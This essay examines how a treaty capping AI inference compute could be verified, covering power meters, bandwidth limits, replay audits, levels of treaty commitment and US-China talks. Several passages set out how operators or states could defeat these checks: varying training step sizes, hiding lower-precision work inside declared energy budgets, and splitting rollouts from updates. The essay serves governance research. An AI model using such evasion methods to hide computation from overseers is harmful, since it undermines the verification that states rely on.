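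Classifiers have a similar problem when used in a new setting. Kimpson tried two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The version trained on disguises caught all the training that ran alongside inference, but labelled every window of honest prompt-reading as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading, but missed the hardest disguise completely. The two experiments recorded current differently, which may explain some of these errors, and a treaty verifier would face such differences at every site.

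### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large job, and the operator might object. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether one meter on a building's power supply would be enough to detect training in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their program detects the once-a-second rhythm that training produces in the power draw and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations where the operator didn't disguise training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

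Varying the amount of work in each training step by extreme amounts was the only one of eight ways to hide training that defeated the program. In its strongest form, this method hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, it also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93 to 267%.

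Nobody has tried this at a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues had to assume how much the power draw of inference fluctuates, and other machines with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. They also did not model a battery large enough to smooth out the building's power draw. Data centres have an innocent reason to install one, because such large swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid.

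Power draw might also show how much computation a site did, since every operation takes energy. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, and the operator controls all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could miss. If we ignore overheads such as cooling, the hidden work can reach this share of the chip's capacity, provided it fits into the time the declared work leaves free:

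h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one of its operations could take, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. Suppose the declared work uses half the chip's capacity, each of its operations could take between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and each lower-precision hidden operation takes 0.5. If the operator does the declared work at 1.0 units per operation but the verifier has to allow for 1.4, the difference of 0.4 leaves enough energy for hidden work to use 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 40%, of the chip's capacity.

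Measurements on Nvidia's A100 gave a worst case of 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip computes faster with shorter numbers. A schedule designed to draw the same energy as honest work hid at least 41%, so power readings alone are a poor way to enforce a cap on quantity. Under the strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the worst case fell to 5.9%. At a site with 20,000 chips, that would still allow hidden work equal to that of about 1,200 chips. Baker and colleagues propose this kind of combination, using replay to confirm the declared work and power sensors to check that it accounts for the total.

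### Limits on bandwidth between servers

A bandwidth limit makes training impractically slow but does not detect it. Five of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on bandwidth or delay.

Scher and Thiergart use the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as an example, running on groups of 128 H100s. In training, each group must send and receive about 812 GB of corrections every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB a second in each direction. In inference, the same group takes in at most about 40,000 tokens a second, or 85 KB. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. New methods for training across distant sites might reduce the training figure by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting bandwidth between groups to 125 KB a second, which would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold.

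At 125 KB a second, loading the model would take about 75 days. The operator would therefore need short periods of full bandwidth, perhaps every 48 hours, and someone would have to check the data transferred during them. Each group might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals. Models that produce images or video would need more bandwidth than the limit allows.

Google's public figures give another estimate of what ordinary inference needs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* starts from 480 trillion tokens a month and about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 30,000 racks of 100. With 2.6 million seconds in a month, each rack handles

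480 × 10^12 / (30,000 × 2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 6,200 tokens a second

At four bytes per token, this is about 25 KB a second. The post gives the rate as 12 billion tokens a second per rack, which is about two million times too high. But its bandwidth estimate of 20 KB a second is close to correct, so the error doesn't affect its proposed limit of 100 KB a second per rack.

A bigger problem is that the token figure is older than the chip count, which is from late 2025. By then Google was announcing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, as The Decoder reported. By May 2026 the monthly total was over 3.2 quadrillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

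| Google's tokens per month | Tokens per second per rack, with 30,000 racks | KB per second per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 480 trillion | 6,200 | 25 |
| 1.3 quadrillion | 17,000 | 67 |
| 3.2 quadrillion | 41,000 | 165 |

Google surely had more racks by May 2026, but it would have needed about 49,000 to stay within 100 KB a second. These figures are also averages over all racks. If half the racks were training models, each of the others would carry twice as much text, and busy hours would raise the peak further. A treaty would therefore have to raise the limit as inference becomes more efficient. There is room for this, since 165 KB a second is about 80 times less than the 13.1 MB a second that the most bandwidth-efficient training would need.

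### Reinforcement learning

All of these methods work best when training consists mostly of backward passes and updates. In reinforcement learning, however, generating rollouts takes most of the time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that developers generate rollouts with the same software that serves customers. Earlier studies they cite found that rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step's time. With shorter answers, they measured 49 to 58%.

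Rollouts take a larger share of the time as models reason for longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that they took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for its other training stages combined, excluding the original training of the models it built on. Generation took 81% of each step for the smaller of its two models and 87% for the larger.

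These are shares of time. Rollouts can be a much smaller share of the operations, because chips run far below their peak speed when they generate tokens. If chips reach 5% of their peak speed when generating and 40% when training, generation takes 73% of the time even if it accounts for a quarter of the operations.

If the rollouts and the updates happen on the same chips, a monitor still has a good chance of detecting the training. A step for the smaller Cantonese model took 462 seconds, 373 of them for generation, which left 89 seconds for the update and other tasks. Kimpson's monitor detected episodes as short as 5 seconds. But Kimpson, like Gargiulo and Kulp, tested only fine-tuning, so nobody knows how well these detectors would work on reinforcement learning.

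Detection is much harder if the operator splits the work as in the earlier example, with rollouts on declared chips and updates at a hidden site, because the declared chips then show only the signals of inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that bandwidth limits may not slow this kind of training much. The declared chips must still receive each new version of the model. At 100 KB a second, a complete 500 GB model would take 58 days to arrive, but a 3 GB model would take about 8 hours and a 100 MB LoRA addition 17 minutes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that developers could tolerate delays of a few hours. To stop the developers, the verifier would have to replay outputs or wipe the chips' memory far more strictly than anyone has yet demonstrated.

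How much it matters that a detector labels rollouts as inference depends on the treaty. The label is correct under an inference cap that counts all work that runs a model without updating it, but under a ban on training it would hide most of a violation.

### What the signals leave out

A meter or probe may show that a chip is running a model, but none of these experiments could identify which one. A retrained version with the same structure does the same operations as the original with different numbers, so an operator could probably replace a declared model with a more dangerous version without changing the signals much.

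The signals also contain no information about the customer. Answering a programmer in Jakarta draws the same current as answering a ministry in Beijing. Power meters therefore can't help with attribution, which still depends on accounts, contracts and ownership records.

The signals also can't show whether the inference was for AI research. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to look much the same whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Rahman and Tajdari count this as an advantage, because a verifier can monitor chips without reading anyone's data. Very fast probes might reveal more than an operator would like, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered parts of a model, and even users' text, from physical signals. But an agent that writes software for an online shop and one that writes software for training the next model may run on the same chips, with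 the same weights. To tell them apart, inspectors would need the operator's records of what each agent was working on, or testimony from the staff who assigned the work.

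## Writing the checks into an agreement between rival states

Inspectors can use only the records, sites and witnesses that a treaty gives them access to. Each kind of access exposes secrets, so rival governments are unlikely to grant every kind at once. A negotiator could propose a series of steps, starting with published figures and ending with a cap that inspectors enforce.

### Four levels of commitment

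| Commitment | What someone has to verify | What it exposes | What a cheater gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish totals | That the totals are plausible | The scale of a country's AI use | A better starting point for later quotas |
| Declare sites and capacity | That the list is accurate and complete | Where the military and the intelligence services keep their chips | Hidden capacity for later |
| Accept checks on declared sites | That the logs are true and the chip time adds up | Weights, software and prompts, if the audit room leaks | Unexplained time at declared sites, and all the time at hidden ones |
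| Accept a hard cap, with inspection of suspected sites | All of this, and that no large site is missing from the list | Whatever is in the buildings that inspectors enter | Several times the inference of a rival that complies |

Publishing totals is the easiest commitment to accept because it requires no inspections. Foreign analysts can compare the totals with chip sales and satellite images, but this exposes only large misstatements. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger ran from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so any figure in that range would have looked plausible. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

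A state gains little at first from reporting a false total, since nobody has promised to use less compute. It gains later if negotiators base quotas on the published figures. A state that uses 100 units and reports 125 can accept a 20% cut without switching off any chips. Scher suggests a simple safeguard for research bans that would also work here. Five or more employees from different divisions would sign each statement, so a false total would need at least five people willing to sign it.

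A list of sites reveals much more, and a rival's hackers and missile planners could use it to choose targets. But the list also makes violations much easier to prove. If a satellite finds a large AI site that is not on the list, the state has broken the treaty, whatever the site's chips were used for.

Finding such a site may not require the state's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need, and calls those that need little or none "national technical means". Scher points out that arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allow these methods and forbid interference with them. A treaty on inference could copy that rule and, for example, ban roofs that hide cooling equipment from satellites.

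Checks on declared sites use the taps, replays and meters. The state in the earlier example declares 2.85 million of its 3 million H100-equivalents. If 4.2% of the declared chip time stays unexplained, that equals about 120,000 chips running constantly. Together with the 150,000 undeclared chips, the state could have 270,000 chips, or 9% of its stock, doing unchecked work.

A hard cap makes hidden chips far more valuable. Without one, 150,000 hidden chips add about 5% to the inference that the state hiding them can run, and its rival is also using all of its chips. If both states accept a cap of 10^25 FLOP a month, the hidden chips, running at 10% of their peak speed, add 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP a month, so the cheater can run nearly five times as much inference as its rival. A tight cap therefore needs much better verification than a loose one.

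It also requires inspectors to enter places the host would rather keep closed. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this easier to accept through "managed access", which lets the host cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. This would work less well for AI, because an inspector cannot tell whether a covered rack holds AI chips.

### Tools that work on companies but not on states

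Ansari rated fifteen of the survey's twenty inference-stage mechanisms "currently deployable", but none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

These findings are compatible because most of the fifteen mechanisms rely on an honest operator. The mechanisms did better against users. Thirteen were adequate against users with few resources, six against moderately capable users, and three against users with the resources of a state.

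Only attestation, rate limits and the signing of tool calls were even partly effective against a state that runs the models. In signing, the provider adds a cryptographic signature to the record of each step in which an agent uses a tool, so nobody without the key can alter the record later. Signing was the strongest mechanism in the survey, and Ansari did not rate it inadequate against any adversary. But a state that controls the provider might obtain the key, and a genuine signature does not show that the record is complete.

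One author made the ratings, based partly on documentation from four vendors. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Agreement was 0.74 (substantial) on a standard measure and 0.53 (moderate) on a version that treats all disagreements alike.

The second rater checked only how ready the mechanisms are, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's judgement alone. It is still convincing, because a government that runs its own servers is outside the platforms where most of these tools work.

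### Three reports on verification between states

Three reports deal more directly with what rival states could check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) is the clearest on timing. It classes rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. These rules cover deployment as well as development, so they include inference.

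The Oxford plan requires special hardware in existing data centres, as well as a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run checks on confidential data. The plan is designed to work even if developers can train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty has to cover that secret work too.

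Baker and colleagues, also writing in July 2025, describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself.

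Several layers together are much harder to defeat than one. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time, and the three that rely on people would all miss it 12.5% of the time. Those three are probably not fully independent, since a state that limits its secret project to a few loyal people weakens all of them at once.

Baker and colleagues mostly consider rules about which models, data and code an operator may use, such as a rule that a model must pass certain tests before wide deployment. A cap on inference instead limits how much an operator may run. But to show that an operator ran only what was allowed, the verifier would already have to account for the chips' time, and that would provide much of the evidence needed to verify a cap.

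*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint US-Chinese paper published on 24 November 2026, discusses how to turn governance goals into claims that someone can check. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. An auditor's visit presumably belongs to the first, a cryptographic proof to the second and a device in the data centre to the third. The abstract presents this as support for shared safety commitments and does not mention a limit on inference. The paper is useful mainly as evidence that researchers from both countries can agree on a set of methods to study.

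The reports differ on how much states could do now. The Oxford report says states cannot yet verify compliance with data-centre rules. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Shih and colleagues give no timetable in their abstract, saying only that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

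Part of the difference comes from scope. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while the Oxford authors want rules that also cover small data centres. Covering only the larger projects may be enough for training, but it leaves a gap for inference. By the earlier estimate, 33 servers, or 264 chips, could write as many tokens as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents did in the same 88 hours.

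Even if the five years of serious effort had started when the Oxford report came out, they would not end until mid-2030, so a treaty signed in 2027 would have to depend mostly on chip counts, satellites, inspectors and informants. These are enough to verify a declaration of sites, but not a tight cap on inference.

### What nuclear and chemical inspections teach

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with material accounts that do not balance exactly. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. Up to 80 kg could be missing, and inspectors could not tell theft from measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so 80 kg would be enough for ten. The Agency therefore supplements the accounts with cameras, seals and frequent visits.

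A treaty on inference would have the same problem, so it should state in advance how much unexplained chip time it allows and what happens above that level. Every site would be in breach in its first week if the treaty allowed none. If the treaty didn't set a number, the parties would argue about it after an accusation, when neither could safely give way.

The comparison fails once something has gone missing. Stolen plutonium still exists, so inspectors may find it years later, and tiny particles of it can stick to surfaces in the building where someone handled it. A chip keeps no trace of an inference job once the operator has wiped its memory. An electricity meter may show that the chip was working, but inspectors cannot find out later what it worked on. They have to collect that evidence while the job runs, as the taps in the replay designs do.

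A thief also has to collect enough plutonium for a weapon and then hide it, whereas the result of secret inference, such as a method for breaking into a bank, can fit on a memory card.

No state has ever used the challenge inspections, and inspection rights in a new treaty could also go unused. One likely reason is that a government has to publicly accuse another to request an inspection. A treaty could avoid the accusation by giving each side a fixed number of visits a year that need no justification. New START allowed 18 a year, although only at declared facilities. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search.

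*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, the 2023 study that estimated how many chips inspectors would have to sample, concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems in verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. It recommends developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware, and building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. This is a good argument for declaring sites now, even though nobody could yet enforce a cap.

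### Monitoring what inference is for

A treaty that banned particular uses, such as automated AI research, could leave ordinary customers unaffected, but verifying it would require access to the content of inference. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, five of which apply to declared chips. Among those five, Scher ranks monitoring the content of inference second, behind reviewing training runs for new methods.

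Cankaya intends the replay system described earlier to be able to check that a site runs only approved models and does not use them for prohibited purposes. A program that both sides had approved would read the sampled requests in the audit room. Lawfare describes how cryptography could do something similar without a shared room, by letting one party prove that it ran the agreed program on its private data.

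Both methods keep the text away from the foreign government only if the program is reliable. If it scans 10,000 jobs a month and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones, someone has to examine about 200 innocent jobs each month. An operator who knows what the program looks for could also have its agents describe AI research as something else.

Monitoring of this kind would also be easy to abuse. Ansari likens monitoring individual queries more to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and thinks it unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow enough of it for effective enforcement. An update could make a program that searches for AI research search for criticism of the government instead. At a minimum, no state should be able to change the program alone.

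The treaty would intrude much less on privacy if it applied content checks only to a developer's internal inference. Internal research agents are the most likely to do the prohibited work, and checking them involves no customer's text. Scher also expects close monitoring of AI systems to meet fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring of human researchers. However, the checks would expose more of the developer's trade secrets. The developer could also try to disguise its own agents as a customer, so auditors would have to check who owns the largest customer accounts.

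An even less intrusive rule would specify which model the agents may use. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* suggests that states might want to verify that the model serving internal AI research is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. Inspectors could test this by replaying a sample of requests on the approved weights. Nobody would need to judge whether a piece of work counted as AI research, but the rule would not limit how much research the approved model did.

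### Changing the rules and leaving

An agreement on inference would need frequent revision. New chips need a conversion rate into H100-equivalents, auditors need to approve new serving software, and efficiency gains weaken the cap. Technical staff could handle the first two using published tests. Governments will want to set the cap themselves because it affects each state's power, and they may not agree.

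The default that applies when states cannot agree on a new cap is as important as the starting number. If the old cap continues, it permits more capability every year, and the state that benefits most can block any change. If the cap expires, a state that wants to leave only has to refuse to renew it. An automatic reduction is the safest of these defaults for a treaty that aims to hold capability down, because a state that considers the cap too strict then has to persuade the others to change it.

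The treaty should also specify what counts as refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal can be taken as a sign of a real violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. An operator that disconnected a tap would then be in breach even if nobody learned what it ran while the tap was disconnected. Taps can also fail by accident, so the rule would need to allow a short period for repairs, and the chips behind the tap should stay off until it works again.

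A state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced that it was leaving in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. A state that left an inference treaty could act much faster, because it would already have the chips and the models. If it ran 3 million H100-equivalents at 10% of their peak speed, it would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP on its first day after leaving. Under a treaty allowance of 10^25 FLOP a month, the same amount of computation would have taken more than two and a half months.

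A notice period would help only if the cap and the inspectors stayed in place until the last day. Even then, it would give the other side time to prepare for the increase but wouldn't prevent it. States could get more protection by agreeing that metered chip licences, if anyone manages to build them, would still need both sides' signatures during the notice period.

### What the United States and China have agreed

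Official talks between China and the United States have fallen well short of this. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed until this year, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. A single round of AI talks in Geneva that year made no meaningful progress, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

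Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. They formally established the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

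Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports.

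The incident channel is also vague. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two leaders then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

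None of these commitments limits inference or gives anyone the right to check a data centre. They do not reach the first of the four levels, because neither government has promised to publish how much compute its country uses. An incident channel could still help a later treaty, since the parties would need a way to ask each other about a failed tap or an unexplained site before making public accusations.

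In their July letter "Pacing the Frontier", people inside the AI companies proposed pacing automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down through international coordination, but did not propose a cap. Any serious attempt to pace this research would have to deal with internal inference. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. That would be the most direct route from the existing talks to the checks described here.

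Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed American legislation in November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period comes closest to a rule on inference, because it would forbid one use of a finished model for a fixed time. It would not limit how many agents a company ran on its older models during the wait, or on the new model afterwards.
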